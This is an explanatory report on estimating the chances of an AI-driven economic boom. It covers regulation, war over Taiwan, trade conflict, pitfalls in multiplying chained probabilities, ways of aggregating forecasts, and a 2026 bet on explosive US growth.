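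Many participants in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought rapid AI progress would make governments more likely to act in the long run, especially to support people's incomes. Some suggested that governments had done little so far because AI had not caused enough disruption. Erdil and Besiroglu instead argue that regulating AI may meet less resistance if it turns out to be less valuable than growth models predict. Strict rules would then be most likely to last where they reduce growth the least.

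Even a government that cared only about its citizens' welfare might respond to faster progress by slowing adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because more can go wrong before it learns how dangerous the technology is. The model describes what governments should do, and real governments may act differently.

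A forecaster therefore needs the probability of strict rules if AI progress is rapid, which may be very different from their overall probability. Suppose she gives strict rules a 40 percent chance if progress is rapid and 5 percent if it is not. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, the economists' average, then the overall chance of strict rules is about 10 percent. If she used that 10 percent to lower her estimate of the chance of a boom under rapid progress, she would be using only a quarter of the right probability.

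### What probabilities have forecasters published?

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030. People who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and to new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate the use of AI rather than its release.

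A single government could meet the condition by holding up one model for a few weeks, with almost no effect on growth, so these are not probabilities of a pause. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the condition because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows how quickly a government can act.

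Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus considered a voluntary pause very unlikely. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three companies would halt all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. The community forecast fell from 2.5 to 0.1 percent. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a shared commitment to constrain AI's capabilities, and its forecast fell from 10 to 0.5 percent. Such forecasts naturally drop as a deadline approaches, and they are a poor guide to whether governments will impose a pause over the next ten or twenty years.

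The expert panel's forecasts of AI accidents offer a rough way to estimate that. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert also thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035. A forecaster who thinks one such event in five would lead to a long pause would add about 6 percentage points to the chance of a pause. One in five may be too high, since plane crashes that killed far more than 50 people have led to stricter safety rules without ending air travel.

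## How are war and trade conflict weighed?

A war could end an AI boom even in countries where the law doesn't restrict AI. It could cut off the supply of advanced chips, make energy more expensive, or break the trade and investment links that AI companies rely on. Rivalry between countries can also speed up AI development, because governments that fear falling behind spend more on it. Forecasters have to judge how likely a conflict is and how much it would reduce the chance of high growth.

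### The energy shock of 2026

In early 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published three versions of its forecast for world growth that year. The reference forecast in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) was 3.1 percent and assumed a short war. Forecast growth was 2.5 percent in the adverse scenario and about 2 percent in the severe one, in which energy disruption lasted into 2027. Without the war, the IMF would have forecast 3.4 percent, according to Shepparton News.

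The IMF did not assign probabilities to the three versions. Separately, it estimated a 25 percent chance that world growth in 2026 would fall below 2 percent, and about a 35 percent chance of a US recession, meaning growth below 1 percent for the year. Its economists calculated these chances by simulating shocks like those of past decades, with extra weight on bad years and on the oil crises of the 1970s. A blockade of Taiwan has no close parallel in those decades, so the percentages probably leave out most of that risk.

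The war lasted much longer than the reference forecast assumed. By October the IMF expected oil to average about $96 a barrel for the year, up from the $82 it had assumed in April. Oil traders had not foreseen the rise either. In July, futures prices had implied an average of $78, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). Yet the October forecast for world growth was again 3.1 percent. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong investment in AI had offset the energy shock.

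Oil producers and users also adapted. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if supply had not responded. New routes, extra production elsewhere, stored oil and the world economy's lower dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

A loss of that size in one year hardly changes the probability of a high-growth scenario, which needs growth to be several percentage points higher for years. The United States also exports more energy than it imports, and the IMF's forecast for US growth in 2026 was 2.3 percent in both April and October. Another shock could do more harm because oil stocks have run down. Hou (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* that the IMF warned that energy limits could weaken the momentum from AI.

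The chief economists whom the World Economic Forum consulted for its September 2026 outlook named geopolitical conflict and falling asset prices among their main concerns. AI was their leading source of optimism. They saw trade and investment still adapting even as the world economy split further into rival blocs.

### What would a conflict over Taiwan cost?

Advanced chips are much harder to replace than oil. According to Bloomberg Economics (2026), Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in phones and data centres. The table gives Bloomberg's estimates of how much each kind of crisis would reduce GDP in the first year.

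| | War between the US and China | Blockade of Taiwan | Higher tension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |

In the blockade scenario, makers of phones and other advanced electronics lose 60 percent of their output, and makers of cars and home electronics lose 30 percent. In the war scenario, the losses outside China rise to 75 and 65 percent, respectively, because China stops exporting its own chips and the fighting disrupts shipping. Bloomberg Economics then adds the damage to suppliers such as metal producers, the end of trade between the United States and China, and a financial shock like the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It assumes that both crises last a year, though a real blockade would probably end sooner.

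These estimates assume that output falls in step with the supply of chips. Stockpiles could reduce the loss, but a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that needs chips stopped production completely. The oil shock of 2026 shows how much adaptation can reduce a loss, but oil producers could use other routes and wells, while nobody can build an advanced chip factory within a year. The US figure may also be too low, because it leaves out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals and because US share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

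The supply of computing power matters more to an AI boom than first-year GDP does. Data centres would keep running the chips they already had. If AI companies had been doubling their stock of chips every year and a war removed 62 percent of the new supply, the stock would still grow by 38 percent in the first year. The loss could be greater than 62 percent, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Better algorithms would still get more work out of the existing chips. A blockade that left the factories intact would therefore mostly delay a boom, while the destruction of the factories could hold it back for many years.

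Recovery from a war could also push US growth above 5 percent for a year, even without AI, because making up a 6.6 percent loss requires 7.1 percent extra growth.

### How likely is a blockade or an invasion?

Bloomberg Economics considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now, and it rates higher tension as the most likely of its scenarios for the next five years. Hobepappel (2026) argues in *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, will probably not attack in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of China's red lines. Growth forecasters also need a numerical probability and a date, which they get mainly from forecasting platforms and betting markets.

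On a Metaculus question about when China will invade Taiwan (casens, 2022), forecasters in October 2025 gave a 12 percent chance of an invasion by the start of 2028. That is nearly 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. By June 2026, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 41 percent chance of an invasion by 2035 if China does not renounce the use of force, and 10 percent if it does. The 41 percent also works out at about 6 percent a year, but only 19 people had answered that question.

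Betting prices in 2026 implied a higher risk. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) reports that on 11 April Polymarket traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at 9 percent. By late April the price had fallen to 7.5 percent, according to The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026). Those prices imply a risk of about 11 or 12 percent a year. They probably overstate the risk, because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain, so too few people do it.

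Smaller incidents are much more likely. In March 2026, forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's question *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) gave a 23 percent chance that Taiwan would accuse China of landing troops on the Pratas Islands by the end of the year. Such an incident would probably lead only to higher tension, which Bloomberg Economics expects to cost 0.2 percent of world GDP.

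### How much does the risk lower a growth forecast?

Suppose a forecaster thinks the platforms are too pessimistic and puts the risk of a war or long blockade at 3 percent a year. The chance of avoiding both is 0.97 for one year and 0.97⁷, or 0.81, for seven years. That leaves a 19 percent chance of a war or long blockade within seven years.

The forecaster then has to judge how much a conflict would reduce the chance of high growth. In the earlier example of adoption lags, she gave a growth surge by 2033 a 15 percent chance. If that figure ignores war, and a conflict with a 19 percent probability would halve the chance of a surge, the new probability is 0.15 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.5), or 13.6 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

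| Risk per year | Chance of conflict in seven years | Surge by 2033 if a conflict halves its chance | Surge by 2033 if a conflict rules it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| 6% | 35% | 12.4% | 9.7% |

Even if the chance of a conflict is 6 percent a year and every conflict rules out a surge, the forecaster's original probability of 15 percent falls by only about a third. Changing the weights on the adoption lags had a larger effect, cutting it to 5 percent. It is also more realistic to assume that a conflict halves the chance of a surge than that it rules one out, since some conflicts would be short and others would begin only after the surge had started.

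Over longer periods, a conflict becomes more likely but lowers the forecast less. If the chance of a conflict is 3 percent a year, the chance of at least one by 2050 is about 52 percent. But a war in 2030 would leave twenty years to rebuild chip factories before 2050, so it would remove a much smaller share of the chance of a boom by 2050 than of a boom by 2033.

The risk of war may also depend on AI. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might be more willing to fight over the chips. The forecaster should therefore use the risk of war given rapid AI progress, as she should for strict regulation. She should also check that her starting figure excludes the risk of war. Unconditional forecasts like those in the survey by Karger and colleagues already include that risk, so lowering them for war would count it twice.

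### Tariffs and export controls

Geopolitical tension can slow growth even without a war. The IMF found that a typical rise in a country's geopolitical risk (one standard deviation) lowers its GDP by about 0.8 percent after a year. About a tenth of the loss comes from higher oil prices, and most of the rest from households and companies spending less.

Lasting trade barriers also hinder the spread of technology and ideas. The IMF cites estimates that splitting world trade into blocs would lower world GDP by 0.3 to 7 percent after ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, the highest estimate lowers growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, which could reduce 4 percent growth to 3.3 percent but could not stop explosive growth. In one of its April scenarios, the IMF combined a surge in US investment in AI with a tariff war between the United States, China and the euro area. The AI surge raised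 US GDP by 0.5 percent in 2027, while a 20-point rise in tariffs lowered it by 0.4 percent in 2026.

Export controls change where AI-driven growth happens more than whether it happens. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls make computing scarcer in China, which probably slows AI there. American chip companies lose sales, but while chips are scarce, American AI companies can buy some of the chips that would have gone to China. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the two countries account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, so few other buyers compete for them. The controls may therefore raise US growth slightly while lowering China's. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry,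 which would weaken the controls' effect on forecasts for the 2040s.

China could also restrict exports of its own AI technology. Chinese companies could still use it at home, so the controls would affect China's growth mainly through lost foreign sales. The United States would be little affected because it has leading models of its own. The controls would matter most to hospitals, banks and governments in other countries that want to run new Chinese models on their own computers, and could slow adoption there.

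Restrictions on raw materials could do more damage than either set of controls. The IMF warns that restricting critical inputs such as rare earth minerals might disrupt global supply chains.

### Spending out of rivalry

Rivalry can also raise growth, because governments pay for data centres, research and weapons that private investors would not. The IMF found that past peacetime booms in defence spending were consistent with a multiplier above 1, meaning each extra dollar of spending raised GDP by more than a dollar.

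Such spending lifts growth only while it keeps increasing. With a multiplier slightly above 1, a government would have to increase its spending by nearly 3 percent of GDP every year to add 3 percentage points to annual growth. The United States did more than that in the Second World War, but output fell when the war ended. The IMF warns that a surge in military spending can draw resources away from better uses. State spending could therefore lift growth for a few years, but it would contribute to a lasting boom only if it made AI improve or spread faster.

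### Do AI growth forecasts leave war out?

Many growth forecasts leave out war and trade conflict. The growth models by Acemoglu, by Erdil and Besiroglu, and by the Anthropic Institute have tasks, costs, investment and AI use as their main inputs, which don't include the chance of losing Taiwan's chips. This is reasonable in a forecast that is conditional on no such loss, but it is an error to treat the result as unconditional. Some forecasters estimate the risk of war separately. Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, for example, gave war a 30 percent chance of derailing transformative AI by 2043.

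By contrast, the IMF's reference forecast in April included a war but left out AI's direct effects on productivity. The IMF treated those effects as a possible extra 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of world growth a year in the medium term.

Chip production has not yet spread far enough to other countries to justify leaving war out, though a common defence of doing so is that this spread will make losing Taiwan matter less. Bloomberg Economics assumed that a blockade would cut the output of advanced electronics by 60 percent both in its 2026 estimates and in the earlier version, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. The assumed cut in a war fell from 85 to 75 percent, but this may reflect different assumptions about other countries' factories rather than new factories. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips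 at 92 percent. The difference between that and 62 percent is not good evidence of a decline, because the two figures may count different kinds of chips.

New factories elsewhere should reduce the dependence on Taiwan over time. In its industry analysis for the 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would threaten up to 1.9 million vehicles from the large German carmakers in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030, as the United States and Europe make more advanced chips. Production of AI chips is harder to move because it needs the newest processes, and factories elsewhere still depend on Taiwan for some materials and for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable chip. A forecaster looking to 2030 should therefore assume that a war would cut off most new AI chips, while one looking to 2045 can reasonably assume a smaller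 loss.

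## Can the separate barriers be combined into one probability?

The obvious way to combine separate estimates for each barrier, from slow adoption to a war over Taiwan, is to multiply them. If a boom requires AI to clear every barrier, the probability of a boom is the chance of clearing the first, times the chance of clearing the second given that AI has cleared the first, and so on. This method is mathematically sound, but it has produced some extremely low probabilities, and forecasters disagree about whether to believe them.

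### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that counted an AI as AGI only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They estimated the probability that each of ten steps would succeed by 2043, assuming that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

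| Step | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
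| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.06 percent, so a reader who dismissed all the other dangers would still end up with about 1 percent. The other five steps cover regulation, war, pandemic, depression and delay caused by AI itself. They multiply to 38 percent, which would be the result for a reader who accepted them but was certain about the technology. They therefore reduce the result by a factor of only about 2.7, or 2.4 without the delay caused by AI, whereas the running cost, a single technical step, reduces it more than sixfold. The paper is thus mainly an argument about technology.

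The contest judges' probabilities ranged from 10 to 45 percent, at least 25 times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think such AI is possible, and put the chance of it by 2100 at 41 percent. Sanders later bet on his view against the AI researcher Matthew Barnett.

Their 0.4 percent is the probability of transformative AGI by 2043, not of high growth. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, Sanders commented that they would have given better odds to AI that more than doubled world GDP. The growth models also allow a boom without AI that does nearly everything.

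### Which technical steps does later progress put in doubt?

The 16 percent for running costs looks the most doubtful. This step requires software and hardware together to become at least 100,000 times as cost-efficient. That would take between eight and nine years if algorithms make AI three times as efficient each year, the estimate that the Federal Reserve economists cite, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Counting from 2023, AI would reach that level in the early 2030s, a decade before the deadline. So 16 percent now seems too low, even though the trends might not last that long and they measure the cost of doing things that earlier models could already do. Cutting that cost may be easier than making AI cheap at every human job.

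Part of the pessimism came from comparing computers with brains. A commenter named Paul objected that programs already matched people on many measurable visual tasks, even though the paper's figures implied that matching human vision would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Sanders replied that he expected AI to surpass brains at a growing number of tasks, but he thought the earliest AGI would be expensive and uneven.

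The 60 percent estimate for algorithms also looks low. In 2023 Sanders considered it clear that nobody had the algorithms or data for AGI. AI agents now often finish a day's programming work on their own, although programming is a small part of human work.

The evidence on fast learning is mixed. Sanders's main example was the self-driving car, which was learning more slowly than a teenager despite huge investment. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and determine who won. Companies had to drive real cars for millions of miles because computers can't simulate traffic perfectly. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so machines can learn the task, but it took them many years, much as Sanders's argument implies.

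Spending of about $1 trillion a year on AI makes a massive expansion of chips and power more plausible than it was in 2023, though memory chips are already scarce. The argument that robots are a barrier has held up better. Sanders noted that many people around the world would gladly control robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hired them to do so. This suggests that the robots' hardware was the limit, which better AI alone would not fix.

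Suppose a forecaster now gives the algorithms 90 percent, fast learning 70 percent and low running costs 60 percent, and changes nothing else. The product rises almost tenfold, to 3.9 percent. It should rise further, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer gave wars and depressions so much weight because they expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would arrive close to that deadline, leaving no time to recover from a delay. A forecaster who expects AGI sooner should worry less about delays. If her estimate of the chance of avoiding all five derailments rose from 38 to 60 percent, the product would be 6.3 percent.

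### Why long chains tend to come out too low

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. At 50 percent each, the two remaining stages implied a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

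Trump's nomination surprised many people, and *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver may have been right to think it unlikely at the outset. Silver more likely went wrong in the last two stages. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the next two should be well above 50 percent. If Silver had used the markets' 75 percent for the last two stages together, his overall figure would have been 4.7 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

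jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis at length. One charge is the mistake just described. Even people who know that they should condition on earlier successes find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds.

People also avoid probabilities near 1, and the error compounds over many steps. If ten steps each deserve 95 percent, the product is 60 percent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 85 percent gets 20 percent. A sceptic can push the result as low as she likes by dividing the path into more steps. Caution can also make the product too high, since someone reluctant to say 1 percent may give 10 percent to a nearly impossible step. But in a long list, likely steps usually outnumber nearly impossible ones.

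Yudkowsky's remaining criticism is that forecasters leave out alternative routes. This was also Paul's main criticism of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. He compared their method to a mistaken way of calculating the probability that the sum of five random quantities, each following a bell curve, will be above its average. The correct answer is one half. Someone who required all five to be above their own averages would get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 percent, because that ignores the cases in which a high value makes up for a low one. Advances in AI can make up for one another too. Very efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI could work with clumsier robots.

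Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, as the rule requires. They had assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. This answers the objection about conditioning, but not the one about alternative routes. In Paul's example, the five quantities are independent, so each conditional probability is exactly one half, but 3 percent is still the wrong answer because it requires five separate successes when only the total needs to be good enough.

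Paul also thought that automating research would bring AGI much sooner, because the automated researchers could work on the remaining steps. A reply in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* points out that a forecaster can't assume AGI will help build the chips it needs in order to exist. Weaker AI might help, but in 2023 nothing in its record suggested a sudden leap in building factories and power plants. Paul and Sanders agreed that they differed most on how quickly AI would improve itself.

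Yudkowsky had called the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance of reviving people frozen after death "absolutely ridiculous". Jefftk defends estimating such probabilities step by step, because working through the steps makes people notice obstacles they would otherwise forget. Companies routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and their predictions are much better than guesses made without steps. The companies, however, have data on thousands of visitors at each step, which makes their predictions accurate. The method can also help growth forecasters notice obstacles, but they have no comparable data because no one has observed an economy go through the steps to an AI boom.

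### Barriers that share a cause

Suppose a boom has to clear three barriers and a forecaster gives it a 70 percent chance of clearing each one. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of clearing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

Now suppose the barriers share a cause, such as how well governments and companies cooperate. In a favourable world, which has a probability of 0.6, AI has a 90 percent chance of clearing each barrier. In an unfavourable world, with a probability of 0.4, the chance is only 40 percent. Each barrier taken alone still has a 70 percent chance, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. But the chance of clearing all three is

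0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.4³ = 0.437 + 0.026 = 0.463

or about 46 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable world.

A chain of conditional probabilities gives the same answer if the forecaster updates correctly. Clearing one barrier raises the probability that the world is favourable from 60 to 77 percent, which raises the chance of clearing the next to 79 percent. After two successes, the chance of clearing the last barrier is 84 percent, and 0.70 × 0.79 × 0.84 is 46 percent. However, few people would arrive at 79 and 84 percent by intuition, and the error from getting such figures wrong grows with the length of the chain. With ten such barriers, using 70 percent for each gives 2.8 percent, while the correct answer is 21 percent.

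Success at one step can also make a later one harder. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed higher risks of regulation and war in a world on track for AGI. A shared cause is therefore a reason to think through each conditional probability rather than raise them all.

### Why detailed stories sound too likely

The opposite mistake is to believe an account of success because it is detailed. In one such account, AI automates programming by a certain date, then research, then factories, and growth takes off. Each added event makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If each of five events has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five happen.

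Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the mistake on professional forecasters in 1982. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes the experiment. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since it is one of the ways a suspension could happen. But the group that read about the invasion gave the combination an average probability of 0.47 percent, while the other group gave the suspension alone 0.14 percent. The suspension seemed more believable when the invasion supplied a reason for it.

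Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that listing the parts of an event also makes it seem more likely. One group of students estimated that 58 percent of Americans die of natural causes. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73 percent. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports the same effect among trained intelligence analysts, including those who had used a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses.

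For AI forecasts, this effect can work in either direction, because listing ten ways to reach an outcome, whether failure or success, makes that outcome seem more likely. In his first attempt at an estimate, jefftk included so many categories for "other" problems that they alone came to a 75 percent chance of failure. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the version that inflates success. If someone lists ten independent routes to a boom and gives each one 7 percent, the chance that at least one works is 52 percent. If the right figure for each is 2 percent, that chance is 18 percent. Nobody has a good way to tell 7 percent from 2 percent for a route that no economy has ever taken. The routes are also rarely independent, because most of them fail together if AI stops improving.

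Experts make the same mistake about their own subjects. *Expert Political judgment*, by Collins, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to rate sets of three outcomes that covered every possibility, such as GDP growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. In further experiments, specialists on Canada and Japan worked through increasingly detailed scenarios for those countries' futures, and afterwards their probabilities added up to more than 1. They had found reasons to raise the probabilities of the outcomes they were imagining, but had not lowered the others to match. Open-minded experts, who were usually more accurate, were especially prone to this, perhaps because they could see merit in every story.

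Companies and governments use scenario exercises to help people question fixed ideas, and the exercises do this well. But a forecaster who has just spent an afternoon imagining an AI boom in detail should expect her probability of a boom to be too high until she has spent as long imagining the alternatives.

### A few broad conditions

Forecasters can avoid much of this by replacing the long chain with a few broad conditions that cover every possibility and forecasting growth under each, as Karger and colleagues did with their three scenarios. Suppose the question is whether US growth will average more than 5 percent a year in 2035–2039. A forecaster might ask only whether AI progress has been rapid by 2035 and, if so, whether the world is open to it, meaning that no war has cut off chip supplies and no strict rules keep AI out of most work.

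| Condition | Probability | Chance of growth above 5% | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid progress, open world | 18% | 35% | 6.3 points |
| Rapid progress, obstructed world | 12% | 8% | 1.0 point |
| No rapid progress | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Total | 100% | | 8.0% |

No row in the table requires every barrier to fall. A boom can still happen in an obstructed world or in one where AI improves slowly, so the total includes routes to a boom that a chain would leave out. Causes that several barriers share, such as relations between the United States and China, enter once, through the choice between an open and an obstructed world. The table has only six numbers, so the forecaster can think hard about each.

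She can then check whether her numbers are consistent. She should write down her direct answer to the question before doing the arithmetic, and then compare it with the table's total of 8.0 percent. If she wrote 2 percent or 25 percent, either that answer or the table needs to change. If she redoes the table for growth above 10 percent, the probability in the first row should fall below 35 percent and no row should rise. The table also implies that if a boom happens, there is a 79 percent chance that it came through rapid progress in an open world (6.3 out of 8.0). If she thinks a boom would more likely come despite war or regulation, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

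None of the eleven five-year periods from 1970–1974 to 2020–2024 had average US growth above 5 percent. This base rate fits her 1 percent for a future without rapid AI progress, but it would fit 5 percent nearly as well, because a 5 percent chance per period would still produce eleven periods in a row without such growth more than half the time. Using 5 percent would raise her total from 8 to almost 11 percent. The historical record is little help with her other two rows, which make up most of the total, because AI has never progressed rapidly in this sense before.

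Habits like these are quick to learn. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of geopolitical tournaments. Most questions in those tournaments resolved within months, so the gain may be smaller for forecasts about 2040.

### What other people's forecasts add

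Averaging across people cancels errors that differ from person to person. In the study of intelligence analysts, when the researchers adjusted each analyst's answers to obey the rules of probability and then combined several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61 percent. A simple adjustment is to scale the numbers. If someone assigns 20, 50 and 60 percent to three mutually exclusive outcomes, dividing each by the total of 130 percent gives about 15, 38 and 46 percent.

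The evidence on how best to combine forecasts comes largely from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. The agency sponsored five university teams to look for good methods. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, studied more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock credited the project's success to choosing good forecasters, letting them interact, training them, and using an "extremizing algorithm".

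Extremizing means moving the group's average further from 50 percent. If ten people each say 70 percent for different good reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. A common way to do this is to square the odds. A probability of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or 84 percent.

For AI growth, the same formula would turn an average of 5 percent into 0.3 percent, which could be much too low. The adjustment is right only if forecasters have different reasons for their estimates, and most growth forecasters have read the same papers and seen the same GDP figures. The tournament researchers could also use hundreds of known outcomes to work out how far to adjust the average. There are no known outcomes yet for a boom in the 2040s, so forecasters should probably leave their averages unadjusted.

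Even the choice of average matters when opinions are far apart. Suppose five people put the probability of a boom at 0.4, 2, 5, 10 and 45 percent. The mean is 12.5 percent, and over two-thirds of it comes from the highest forecast. The median is 5 percent and would be the same if the highest forecast were 90. The mean gives weight to what the outlier may know that the others don't, but if she is wrong, it is distorted far more than the median. If a group publishes only one of the two, readers can't see how much its members disagree.

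Groups should also combine their members' final probabilities rather than their estimates for each barrier. Suppose Ana gives each of two barriers a 90 percent chance of being overcome and Ben gives each 30 percent. Multiplying gives them overall probabilities of 81 and 9 percent, which average 45 percent. Averaging their estimates for each barrier first gives 60 percent twice, and multiplying those gives 36 percent. The second method loses the information that Ana is optimistic about both barriers and Ben is pessimistic about both. This is the shared-cause problem again, with people's outlooks as the cause. With ten barriers, the two methods would give 17 percent and 0.6 percent.

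## What do bets and financial markets imply?

Bettors and investors lose money when they misjudge growth, while forecasters lose little when they give a poor probability in a survey. Bets and market prices therefore offer a separate guide to what people believe. But how they convert into probabilities depends on what money would be worth in a boom.

### A $300,000 bet on the American economy

In August 2026, five people used the social network X to arrange a bet on whether the United States would have explosive growth by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would, and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same side. Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against, and so did the economist Benjamin Moll with $40,000. Moll thinks the conditions for double-digit growth are unlikely to all hold at once. The totals are $60,000 for and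 $240,000 against.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms: the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. If the population keeps growing by about 0.7 percent a year, total GDP would have to grow by almost 16 percent. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2030, GDP per person would grow by only about 14.6 percent.

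Three of the clauses are useful models for writing forecasting questions. The previous-peak clause, like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, excludes rebounds from a slump.

The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. A question about a transformed economy needs a fixed definition like this, because adding a billion AI workers to the American population count would cut GDP per person by about three quarters, however fast output was growing.

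Under the close-call clause, if a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors will wait for the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate for that quarter. Revisions made after they settle don't reopen the bet. Without these rules, each side could claim victory by citing a different official figure. The terms are weaker on other disputes, which go to a neutral arbiter whom the bettors will choose later, when each side may know which arbiter would favour it.

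### What do odds of 4 to 1 imply?

The fast-growth side wins $4 for every $1 it risks. At face value, it breaks even if its probability of winning, p, is 20 percent (4p = 1 − p). The bet makes sense for MacAskill if he thinks the probability is above 20 percent and for Moll if he thinks it is below, so 20 percent need not be either man's own estimate.

The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the boom comes. The bettors adjust the stakes for consumer price inflation, but people who have become much richer get less benefit from an extra dollar. If a dollar is worth half as much in a boom, the $4 prize is worth only as much as $2 would be without one. The break-even condition becomes 2p = 1 − p, so p rises to one third.

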